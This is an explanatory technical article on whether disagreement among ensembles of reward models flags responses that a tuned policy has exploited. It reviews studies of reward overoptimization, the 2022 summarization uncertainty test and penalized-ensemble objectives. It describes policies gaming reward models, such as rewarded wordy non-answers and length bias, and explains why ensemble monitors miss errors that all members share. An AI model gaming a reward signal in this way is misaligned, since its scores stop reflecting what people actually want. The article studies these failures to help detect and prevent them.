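# Whether Disagreement Among Reward Models Detects Out-of-Distribution and Exploited Responses

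## What disagreement among reward models measures

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a score instead of text. The score estimates how much people would favour a given response to a prompt. Companies tune chat assistants to get high scores because paying people to judge every response would be too expensive. The scores are least reliable on responses unlike those that people have judged, and tuning tends to produce such responses.

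Researchers often look for untrustworthy scores by training several reward models for the same task and measuring how widely their scores for a single response spread. The models are members of an ensemble, and the spread is the ensemble's disagreement. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of reward hacking in reasoning models, uses the disagreement among three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as a proxy for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. How far this is justified depends on how the models produce their scores.

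### Learning scores from preference pairs

The training data are pairs. For each prompt, an annotator reads two responses and marks the better one. Nobody writes down a score. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the formula gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

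P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

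### Selecting for high scores

The language model that writes the responses is the policy. The simplest way to improve its output leaves its weights alone: sample n responses to a prompt, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most versions include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximize

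average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and grows as the tuned policy puts more probability on responses that the starting policy would rarely write. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed it from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 16 comes to about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and the best of 1,000 to about 5.9. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat the same expression as an upper bound.

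Responses can differ from a reward model's training data even when the KL divergence is small. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the preference pairs usually come from a policy other than the one being tuned. In their dialogue experiments, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses in the preference data, while the policy was a much smaller model from another family. Such a policy can write responses unlike those in the preference data before any tuning against the reward model starts.

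Both methods favour responses whose scores are too high, and Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which this can happen. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the score at a rate of Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises by half as much as the score, so selecting for higher scores still never makes the responses worse on average. In the experiments the true reward did eventually fall, which independent noise of this kind cannot fully explain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to selection moving responses outside the range of the preference data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model learns to add points for length and keeps adding them at lengths where nothing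 in the data supports it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a similar condition for best-of-n, which is open to exploitation when the reward model matches the true reward only on typical samples, and the highest-scoring of thousands of samples is unlikely to be typical.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. To measure it one needs a true reward, and human judgements at every step are too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore put a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in the place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On those labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, holding back a tenth for validation, and then optimized policies against the proxies while recording the gold score. With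 d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold reward = d(α − βd),

a curve that peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline set in later.

Those were small models by present standards, but the method has since been applied to larger ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of preference pairs M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with √log M. This is very slow growth, since this five-hundredfold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%. Their theory bounds the gain by a constant times √min(log M,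 K), where K is the allowed KL divergence, so a policy's divergence from its starting point should be limited to roughly log M. The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, because plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies.

The gold method suits a study of disagreement because every response has a known error, the proxy score minus the gold score once both are on a common scale. The gold reward is still a stand-in for human preferences, though. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the size gap imitates that. They also flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time. Size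 does not help if the gold model makes the same mistakes as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their tuned policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the small ones, and also with a prompted language model that had never seen those data. The language model's evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

### Disagreement and the arbitrary offset

Take an ensemble of K members whose scores for one response are r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄. Its disagreement is the standard deviation

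s = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses this form. Some papers use the variance instead, and Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the mean score to discourage responses the models disagree on.

Ensemble members disagree only if something in their training differs. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model but use different random seeds for preference training, which change the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Some researchers also give each member a different resample of the preference pairs. The members of a pretrain ensemble start from separately pretrained models, which takes far more compute. The differences hardly show on familiar data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of 770 million parameters for a summarization task,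 using five pretraining runs with five finetuning seeds each. The models' accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The preference data do not determine the scores for unfamiliar responses, and each member extrapolates to them differently.

Disagreement among reward models has little to do with disagreement among annotators. If annotators split evenly between two responses, every well-trained model in the ensemble gives the two about the same score, so the ensemble's spread is small even though the preference is as uncertain as it could be.

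Members' scores can also differ widely when their predictions are identical, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding a constant C(x) to all of a member's scores for prompt x changes none of its predictions, and training does not favor one constant over another. Suppose one member scores two responses at 0.5 and 1.5, and another scores them at 3.5 and 4.5. Both imply a 73% chance that people prefer the second response, but the standard deviation across members is 2.1 for each response, which is larger than many real disagreements about quality would produce.

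Offsets can change which response to a prompt shows the most disagreement. Let V be the variance of the members' offsets for a prompt. The raw variance of the scores for one response is its proper variance, plus V, plus twice the covariance between the offsets and the members' individual errors on that response. V is the same for every response to the prompt, but the covariance is not. V also varies across prompts, so ranking responses from many prompts by raw variance may partly rank the prompts by V. Taking the minimum or median score instead does not solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues call such statistics meaningless when the members' offsets differ.

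To remedy this, they add to the training loss a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. This pulls the midpoint of each pair's rewards towards zero. *RewardUQ* includes the same term, calls it a crucial step that practitioners often miss, and says that omitting it inflates standard deviations. The penalty is applied only on the training prompts, so how well it determines the constant on a new prompt depends on how well its effect generalizes.

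One can also correct the scores afterwards by subtracting from each member's score the average that member gives to a batch of ordinary responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues did a coarser version of this, shifting each reward model by a single constant so that the starting policy's average score was zero. This removes an overall offset but leaves the prompt-specific ones. Another option is to pick a comparison response y₀ and take the standard deviation of r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y₀) across members. This cancels the prompt-specific offsets exactly but adds the members' errors about y₀. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factual, do not have this problem.

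### Shared error and individual error

With the offsets out of the way, one can write the score of member k as

r_k(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x, y) + e_k(x, y),

where r* is the true reward, b is the shared error, common to all members, and e_k is the individual error, which averages to zero over the ways in which training could have turned out. The deviation of a member from the ensemble mean is then e_k minus the average of the individual errors. Both r* and b have dropped out. If the individual errors are independent with variance v, the expected value of s² is v, whatever the shared error may be. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is b² + v/K. Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first, so a large ensemble can have an accurate estimate of v and a badly wrong mean.

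How an ensemble is built determines which errors belong to b and which are individual. In a finetune ensemble, a mistake that comes from the common pretrained model is part of b. If the members come from separate pretraining runs, some of that mistake moves into the individual errors and shows up as disagreement. A mistake caused by the preference data, for example by too many long answers among the preferred ones, stays in b in both cases unless the members also learn from different data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that even pretrain ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking because all members share some of the failures.

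The same split appears in the general literature on epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, divides it into variance and bias. The paper argues that bias is as central as variance and that existing methods capture only some of the variance.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows how the variance part can go wrong in a solvable case, linear regression with more parameters than data points. Gradient descent never changes the weights along directions that are absent from the training inputs, so each member keeps its random starting weights there. All members agree on an input that lies entirely within the training directions. On any other input, their standard deviation is α times the length of the part outside those directions, where α is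 the scale of the random starting weights. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the same expression with the width of the prior in place of α. Disagreement therefore grows with unfamiliarity in this model, but its size depends on α, which engineers choose for other reasons. If the training objective instead has only one solution, all members converge on it and the disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. Reward models are not linear regressions, so the result is best read as a reason to distrust absolute values of s.

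A small example shows what follows for selection. Five members score three responses to one prompt, and the offsets are already gone.

| Response | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Disagreement | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2.4, −0.9, −1.2, −0.8, −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| B | −1 | 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9, 0.6, 1.1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

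The first member overrates A by 3.4 points, so using it alone would select A. The other four are within 0.2 points of the true score. This is individual error, which the ensemble handles easily. The mean alone ranks A last, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers A's score further.

B is as bad as A, and all five members overrate it by 2.3 to 2.7 points. Nearly all of that error is shared, and the standard deviation measures only the remaining variation of a few tenths of a point. B therefore scores higher than C, the one good response. A heavier penalty on disagreement widens B's lead because C's scores have a slightly larger spread. The median and the minimum also select B.

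Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example of each case from reward models trained on dialogue preferences. In the first, only one ensemble member scored an off-topic response as good. In the second, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

### Three questions about the signal

Claims that disagreement "works" can mean different things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

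The claim that disagreement detects out-of-distribution responses may mean that disagreement rises on unfamiliar responses. One can test this by comparing average disagreement on responses like those in the preference data and on responses from elsewhere, such as a heavily tuned policy. A clear difference shows that disagreement depends on distance from the data, but not whether the responses are good. An unfamiliar response can be excellent, such as a correct answer in an unusual format, and a system that rejects every response its reward models disagree on will discard such answers.

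It may also mean that disagreement predicts error. Testing this requires a gold reward, so that each response's error can be measured as the absolute gap between the ensemble's mean score and the gold score. The test is the rank correlation between error and disagreement over many responses. It is +1 if responses with more disagreement always have larger errors, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. Ranks are used because the absolute size of s means little. In the example above, C has the smallest error and B the largest, but B has the smallest disagreement and A the largest. The rank correlation is −0.5, though with three responses this is only an illustration.

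The most important claim for safety is that disagreement flags exploited responses, which score high because of a reward-model error but are worse by the gold reward. The right way to test this is to measure the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, meaning the share of exploited responses above a threshold that, say, 5% of sound responses exceed. In the example, a threshold of 1 catches A, misses B and correctly leaves C unflagged. Catching B requires a threshold below 0.16, which also flags C and makes every sound response a false alarm.

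Disagreement can have a fairly high rank correlation with error and still be useless as a detector. Suppose disagreement tracks error fairly well on 1,000 sampled responses, but all members overrate one additional response by the same large amount. That response barely changes the correlation, but best-of-n returns it every time. Penalizing disagreement does not help with that response, and it removes many competing responses that score highly because of individual members' errors. The remaining top-scoring responses are then more likely to be there because of shared error. A correlation measured on ordinary samples may therefore fail to hold on the responses that optimization selects.

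Few studies report a detection rate of this kind. The nearest equivalent is in *RewardUQ*, which places an interval of a fixed multiple of s around each mean score and calls a comparison between two responses confident when their intervals do not overlap. A confident comparison that contradicts the human choice is close to a missed detection, and an unconfident one that agrees with it is close to a false alarm. *RewardUQ* takes its final results from RewardBench, a fixed public set of preference pairs, and excludes reinforcement learning by design, so the rates describe responses that were not optimized to score well with the ensemble.

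## The 2022 summarization test: disagreement only weakly predicted error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports an early test of whether disagreement predicts error in language reward models. Gleave and Irving wanted to use uncertainty to choose which responses to pay people to judge and to keep reinforcement learning away from unreliable scores. They tried only the first use, and their results were mostly negative. The best rank correlation they found between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.36.

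### How they built the ensembles

The task was to predict which of two summaries people prefer. The human choices came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 comparisons from this dataset, TL;DR, for training and 50,719 for testing, plus a validation set. Another 2,284 comparisons, of news article summaries from the CNN/DM dataset, served as the out-of-distribution set because the ensembles never trained on them.

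All members of an ensemble started as copies of one pretrained model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer that outputs a score, then trained the whole network on the preferences. They also used a form of bootstrapping to make the members differ more. For each member separately, they gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability and kept the weights fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the comparisons and shared about half of those with any other member.

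The 2022 test measured disagreement as the variance, across ensemble members, of the predicted probability that people prefer the first summary. This probability depends only on the gap between a member's scores for the two summaries, so each member's arbitrary offset cancels. The probability also compresses large gaps, so the same small spread in the members' score gaps produces between five and six times as much variance when predictions are around 50% as when they are around 88%. Comparisons on which the ensemble is confident will tend to show little disagreement for this reason alone.

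### An oracle in place of the annotators

A single human choice cannot show how far a predicted probability is from the truth. If a model gives one summary a 60% chance of being preferred and the annotator picks the other, the prediction may still be exactly right. The labels were also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues report that their researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with the hired labelers on 77%.

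Gleave and Irving's solution was to train a reward model, which they called the oracle, on all the human data and treat its probabilities as the truth. If the oracle gave the first summary of a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, they drew a new label that favoured that summary with 70% probability. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, using these sampled labels. In the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the response with the higher gold score always wins. Sampling keeps the randomness of human judgements, and the experimenters know the exact probability behind every label.

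The error on a comparison is the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. If q is the oracle's probability and p the ensemble's, the divergence of p from q is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When the oracle's probability is 70%, a prediction of 60% has an error of about 0.02, and a prediction of 90% has an error of about 0.15. Gleave and Irving then computed the rank correlation between this error and the members' variance.

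### How closely variance followed error

The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving's separate plots for the two datasets show that the 0.36 came from the news summaries and that no ensemble exceeded it on the Reddit test set. They say disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in error (0.36 squared), though for a rank correlation this is strictly the variance in the ranks.

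Such a signal is weak. If the two rankings are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, then given two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the same assumption, someone who reviewed the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would find about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors.

It may seem odd that the best figure came from the out-of-distribution set. But the news summaries were not much harder for these models. Gleave and Irving also report how often reward models trained on the full human data agreed with human labels:

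| Parameters | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| 417 million | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 64.8% | 65.9% |

The margins of error range from 1.6 to 5 points, so none of the differences between the datasets is reliable. The news dataset covers unfamiliar subjects, but it is a mild test of what happens when a reward model scores responses it cannot judge. The correlations are within each dataset, so they don't show whether disagreement was higher overall on the news summaries.

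Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the gain they saw with more members, and suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. But the gain may have come from less noise in the variance estimates, which are poor in small ensembles. With three members and normally distributed errors, the standard error of the estimate is as large as the variance itself. With 42 members it is 22% of the variance, so if this noise limited the correlation, most of the improvement has already happened.

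If the 42 members' individual errors are independent, nearly all of the error left in their mean is shared error, which disagreement does not measure. Disagreement can still correlate with shared error if the comparisons that split the members also tend to be the ones they get wrong together, which is plausible for difficult comparisons. Some of the correlation may also come from the use of probabilities, since a given mistake in the score gap produces less variance and a smaller KL divergence when the predictions are near 0 or 100%.

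Larger models had modestly higher correlations. *RewardUQ*, which compared newer methods in 2026, also found that model size matters, along with the choice of starting model. Bootstrapping made less difference than the number of ensemble members. Correlations tended to be slightly higher with bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped at all three model sizes.

### Why calibrated predictions can come with uninformative variance

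The reward models' predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated. Gleave and Irving sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and checked how often the predictions in each group matched the human labels. Predictions made with about 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Larger models and those trained on more data were better calibrated.

An ensemble can be well calibrated even if its disagreement correlates only weakly with error, because calibration compares averages. Suppose an ensemble predicts 70% for every comparison in a group, while the true probability is 60% for half of them and 80% for the other half. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the group, but each is off by ten percentage points. If all members predict 70% each time, their variance is always zero despite these errors.

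The same point follows from splitting up the uncertainty about a label. If p_k is the prediction of member k and p̄ is the average prediction, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right estimates the part due to chance (aleatoric uncertainty), which is the annotator disagreement that would remain however much data the model had. The variance estimates the part due to a lack of knowledge. An ensemble whose three members predict 66%, 70% and 74% has the same average (70%) and total uncertainty (0.21) as one whose members predict 45%, 70% and 95%, but the variance is 0.001 in the first and 0.042 in the second. A calibration test cannot distinguish the two ensembles because it uses only the average.

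Irving gave this explanation on a podcast, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), when the interviewer asked whether the two findings contradicted each other. He used the example of a coin toss. Before the toss, the uncertainty about how the coin will land is all chance. Once it has landed under someone's hand, the odds are still even, but the uncertainty now comes from not knowing the result. Irving said the reward models were right about the odds overall, but the ensembles failed to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

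### Choosing which comparisons to label

Gleave and Irving also tested disagreement in its intended use, active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. They gave a 417-million-parameter ensemble 4,096 human labels from the Reddit training set. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predictions had the highest variance. Over five runs, this did not significantly improve accuracy over picking comparisons at random, on either the Reddit or the news summaries.

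Two other selection rules did no better. One picked the comparison with a prediction closest to 50%. Gleave and Irving suspect this favours pairs that annotators find about equally good, for which another label adds little information. The other rule, Thompson sampling, picked an ensemble member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

This result is weaker evidence against disagreement than the low correlation is, because a good uncertainty estimate could fail in the same way. If all comparisons are about equally informative, no selection rule can beat random choice by much. Gleave and Irving add that the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs, and newly generated ones might have been more informative. The rule may also waste labels on near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024)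 presents a method that selects for both high uncertainty and variety among the prompts. The method substantially reduced the number of labels needed, and according to the paper, the variety term was crucial to avoiding redundant choices.

Random choice is competitive even when no ensemble is involved. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Their selection rule used the policy's own uncertainty and the reward gap between two responses. It brought negligible gains over random choice and took about 20 times as long per update. They suggest this is because responses sampled from a modern policy are already informative enough.

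The oracle experiment avoids these complications because it compares variance with error directly. Gleave and Irving concluded from it that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. They doubted that the selection rule alone was responsible, since by their count choosing by variance had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The 2017 paper, however, describes the rule as a crude approximation that made performance worse in some tasks.

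### The shared starting model and other explanations

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The ensembles that had worked well in earlier research mostly consisted of networks trained from scratch. In their explanation, a reward model can learn from relatively few comparisons only because it stays close to its pretrained starting point, which also keeps the members alike. They therefore suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of a single large one.

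They did not test this explanation, which would have required a comparison with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The members of each ensemble in the paper all started from one model. Eisenstein and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. In the AXRP interview, Irving said that the common starting model confounded the result "a bit", but that he was not confident there were no other causes.

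Evidence supporting his caution appeared later in 2022. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, a DeepMind paper co-written by Irving, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) built ensembles on a single pretrained model, BERT, which has just over 100 million parameters. They trained the ensembles on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and used the variance of the predictions to choose which examples to label. The ensembles needed significantly fewer labels than a carefully tuned baseline trained on randomly chosen examples. A shared starting model therefore does not always make disagreement useless. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because GLUE's labels are correct classes for texts, while the summarization data record preferences. Osband and colleagues also measured savings in labels, which are weak evidence for a positive result as well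 as a negative one because they do not show how closely variance followed error.

Gleave and Irving considered two further explanations. Their ensembles may have been too small, in which case methods that produce many members with less compute could help, such as training only the bias terms of each network. Alternatively, summarization may be an unusually bad case. It is a narrower task than open-ended dialogue, and they had no results from any other task.

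Builders of preference datasets still use ensembles whose members start from the same model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) attaches several small output networks to one pretrained model and estimates uncertainty from the standard deviation of their outputs. Its members share even more than the 2022 members did, because the pretrained model stays frozen and only the output networks are trained.

### A model as the truth, and summaries nobody had optimized

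The oracle, like a gold model, is only a proxy for human preferences. If it overrated some feature of a summary, an ensemble that learned the same bias from the oracle's labels would count as accurate. A neural network's preferences may also be easier for an ensemble to predict than those of human annotators. Both effects hide errors that the members would share if they were trained on real preferences, so the correlation with true error could well be lower than 0.36.

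The comparisons also involved only existing summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues had collected from several sources, including human-written references, untuned models and policies they had trained by reinforcement learning. Those policies had been optimized against OpenAI's reward models, so any errors they had learned to exploit were errors in those models. No policy had been trained against Gleave and Irving's ensembles, and the link between disagreement and error could be weaker still on summaries optimized to exploit the ensembles' errors.

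## Penalizing disagreement against a simulated true reward

Gleave and Irving never optimized anything against their ensembles. Coste and colleagues did so in a 2023 paper, published at ICLR in 2024. They tuned responses to score well with five reward models, subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed, and used a gold model to check whether the responses had really improved. The penalty helped, but this does not establish that disagreement identified the exploited responses, and judging by the paper's own figures, much of the gain had other causes.

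### The simulated preferences

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating training on human feedback. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the better one. For a noisy version of the data, they reversed 25% of these labels.

Each finetune ensemble had five reward models of the same size: 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The models in an ensemble differed only in their random seeds and were trained on the same labels, including the reversed ones.

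The policy being optimized had also written the reward models' training responses, so its first responses resembled the training data, unlike those in the dialogue experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Three ways of combining the scores

If r₁ to r_K are the members' scores for a response, the three objectives are

mean: r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k

minimum: min r_k

penalized mean: r̄ − w × (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²

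where w sets the price of disagreement. Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the penalized mean "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Both are conservative, meaning that they give a response less credit when the members disagree about it.

Suppose one of five members overrates a response by e points and the other four are exactly right. The mean rises by e/5. The minimum does not change, and it overrates the response only if every member does. The variance is 0.16e², so with w = 0.5 the penalized mean changes by 0.2e − 0.08e². The penalty fully cancels the error if e is at least 2.5 points and only partly offsets smaller errors. If all five members overrate the response by e, all three objectives rise by e.

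Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula,

−t log( (1/K) Σ e^(−r_k/t) ).

It describes an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with low scores, with a penalty for shifting set by t. A very large t gives the mean and a t near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2t, so w = 1/(2t). Hahami and colleagues set t by default to the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, w would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues allow the two weights to differ and suggest that a freely chosen w may make up for badly calibrated variances. They stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks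 real uncertainty about the reward, which the formula assumes.

### Results against the gold model

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The gold reward never started to fall under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter ensemble members, all three objectives reached a higher final gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero.

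The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the conservative objectives reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold reward. Runs of 10,000 steps remained stable with the small KL penalty, and the benefits persisted with 35% label noise.

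The results depended little on w. Four or five members did about equally well, and three did noticeably worse.

### How much the penalty added to averaging

Averaging five models reduces the effect of individual models' errors, even without a penalty for disagreement. The ensemble also has five times the parameters of the single model it is compared with. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses a penalized ensemble as a baseline, controls for the difference in size by using smaller models in the ensemble. Comparing the penalized mean with the plain mean of the same five models controls for both averaging and parameter count.

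Coste and colleagues report each objective's win rate, which is how often its final responses score higher under the gold model than those obtained with single reward models. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Members' parameters | Labels | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | noisy | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | clean | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
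| Best-of-n | 44 million | noisy | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | noisy | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | noisy | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 44 million | clean | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO | 44 million | noisy | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | noisy | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, the penalty raised the win rate by 0.4 to 3.6 points over the plain mean. Averaging alone accounts for at least two thirds of the penalized mean's lead over single models in all four rows, and about 95% in two of them. Under PPO, the penalty added 2.1 to 8.2 points, and averaging alone gave almost no improvement with the smallest ensemble members.

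The larger gains under PPO are also harder to attribute to disagreement. In best-of-n, every objective chooses from the same 12,500 responses, so the KL divergence is the same for all of them. A PPO policy can move any distance from its starting point, so a penalty that keeps it close will reduce overoptimization even if the penalty carries no information about errors. The KL penalty does this for a single reward model. In the 44-million-parameter PPO runs with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues gave each objective the KL weight that produced the highest final gold reward, which was 0.1 for the plain mean and 0.01 for the others. With its larger weight, the plain mean came within 2.8 points of the penalized mean.

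Randomly shuffling the disagreement penalties among responses to the same prompt could separate the effect of caution from the effect of information. The average penalty would stay the same, but a response's penalty would no longer depend on how much the reward models disagreed about it. Any advantage of the real penalties over the shuffled ones would then come from the information in the disagreement. Coste and colleagues did not include this control.

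### Variance during training

The most direct evidence about disagreement is a plot of the variance among the 44-million-parameter ensemble members during PPO. When the policy optimized the plain mean, the variance started low and almost tripled with clean labels, and started much higher and grew about 2.5 times with noisy labels. When the policy optimized the penalized mean (with w = 0.1), the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels and by a relatively small amount with clean ones.

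Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that a policy trained on the plain mean exploits whichever member overrates a response, and that the penalty prevents this. The rise under the plain mean supports the first part, because it means that optimization led to responses on which the members disagreed more. The small rise under the penalty is much weaker evidence that the penalty prevents exploitation, because penalizing any feature of the responses makes a policy produce less of it.

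The plot also averages over many responses at each step, so it cannot show whether the responses with the most disagreement had the largest errors. The best-of-n experiments produced about 12.5 million responses with both proxy and gold scores, enough to check this with a rank correlation or a detection rate, but the paper reports neither.

### Why a useful penalty can be a poor detector

Suppose thousands of responses are sampled for each of 100 prompts, and the plain mean selects an exploited response for 30 prompts and a sound one for 70. Disagreement is high on 10 of the exploited responses and 14 of the sound ones, and the penalty replaces all 24 with sound runners-up. The number of exploited responses falls from 30 to 20, even though disagreement detected only a third of them and had a false-alarm rate of 20%. The false alarms do little harm here because a good runner-up is nearly always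 available. If a monitor instead sent the flagged responses to human reviewers, more than half of the responses they reviewed would be sound, and the monitor would miss 20 exploited ones.

A variance penalty can also be justified when there is no shared error at all. Let the true rewards have mean m and variance τ², and let the members' errors be independent and normal with variance v. The best estimate of the true reward is then

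m + (r̄ − m) × τ² / (τ² + v/K),

which for small v is close to r̄ − v(r̄ − m)/(Kτ²). For five members, τ = 1 and a response scoring 2.5 points above average, this is r̄ − 0.5v. The correction has the same form as the penalized mean with w = 0.5, and its only purpose is to discount the individual errors that averaging has left over. It helps because v differs between responses. If v were the same everywhere, the penalty would be pure noise, since the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent.

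Five ensemble members also give a poor estimate of v. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance at about 71%. If errors on different responses were independent, about 220 of 12,500 responses with the same v would by chance have an estimated variance below a tenth of v, and so would receive little penalty.

### Why random label noise suits ensembles

Reversing a quarter of the labels at random does not change which response a reward model should prefer. With unlimited data, the model would learn that the better response wins 75% of the time instead of always, and would still rank the responses correctly, with smaller gaps. The harm comes from fitting particular reversed labels in a finite dataset. These labels do not consistently favor one kind of response, and how strongly each one affects an ensemble member depends partly on the member's seed. Some of the resulting error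 therefore differs between members, which fits the higher starting variance that Coste and colleagues saw with noisy labels. Members also share some of the error, because all five were trained on the same reversed labels.

Human annotators often do make mistakes in a common direction. Suppose annotators pick the longer response in a quarter of all pairs without reading either, and judge the rest perfectly. If the longer response is better half of the time, only 12.5% of the labels are wrong. That is half the error rate in the noisy data, but every ensemble member learns the same error of rewarding length, and more data only strengthens that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preference data and found exploits that their ensembles did not remove.

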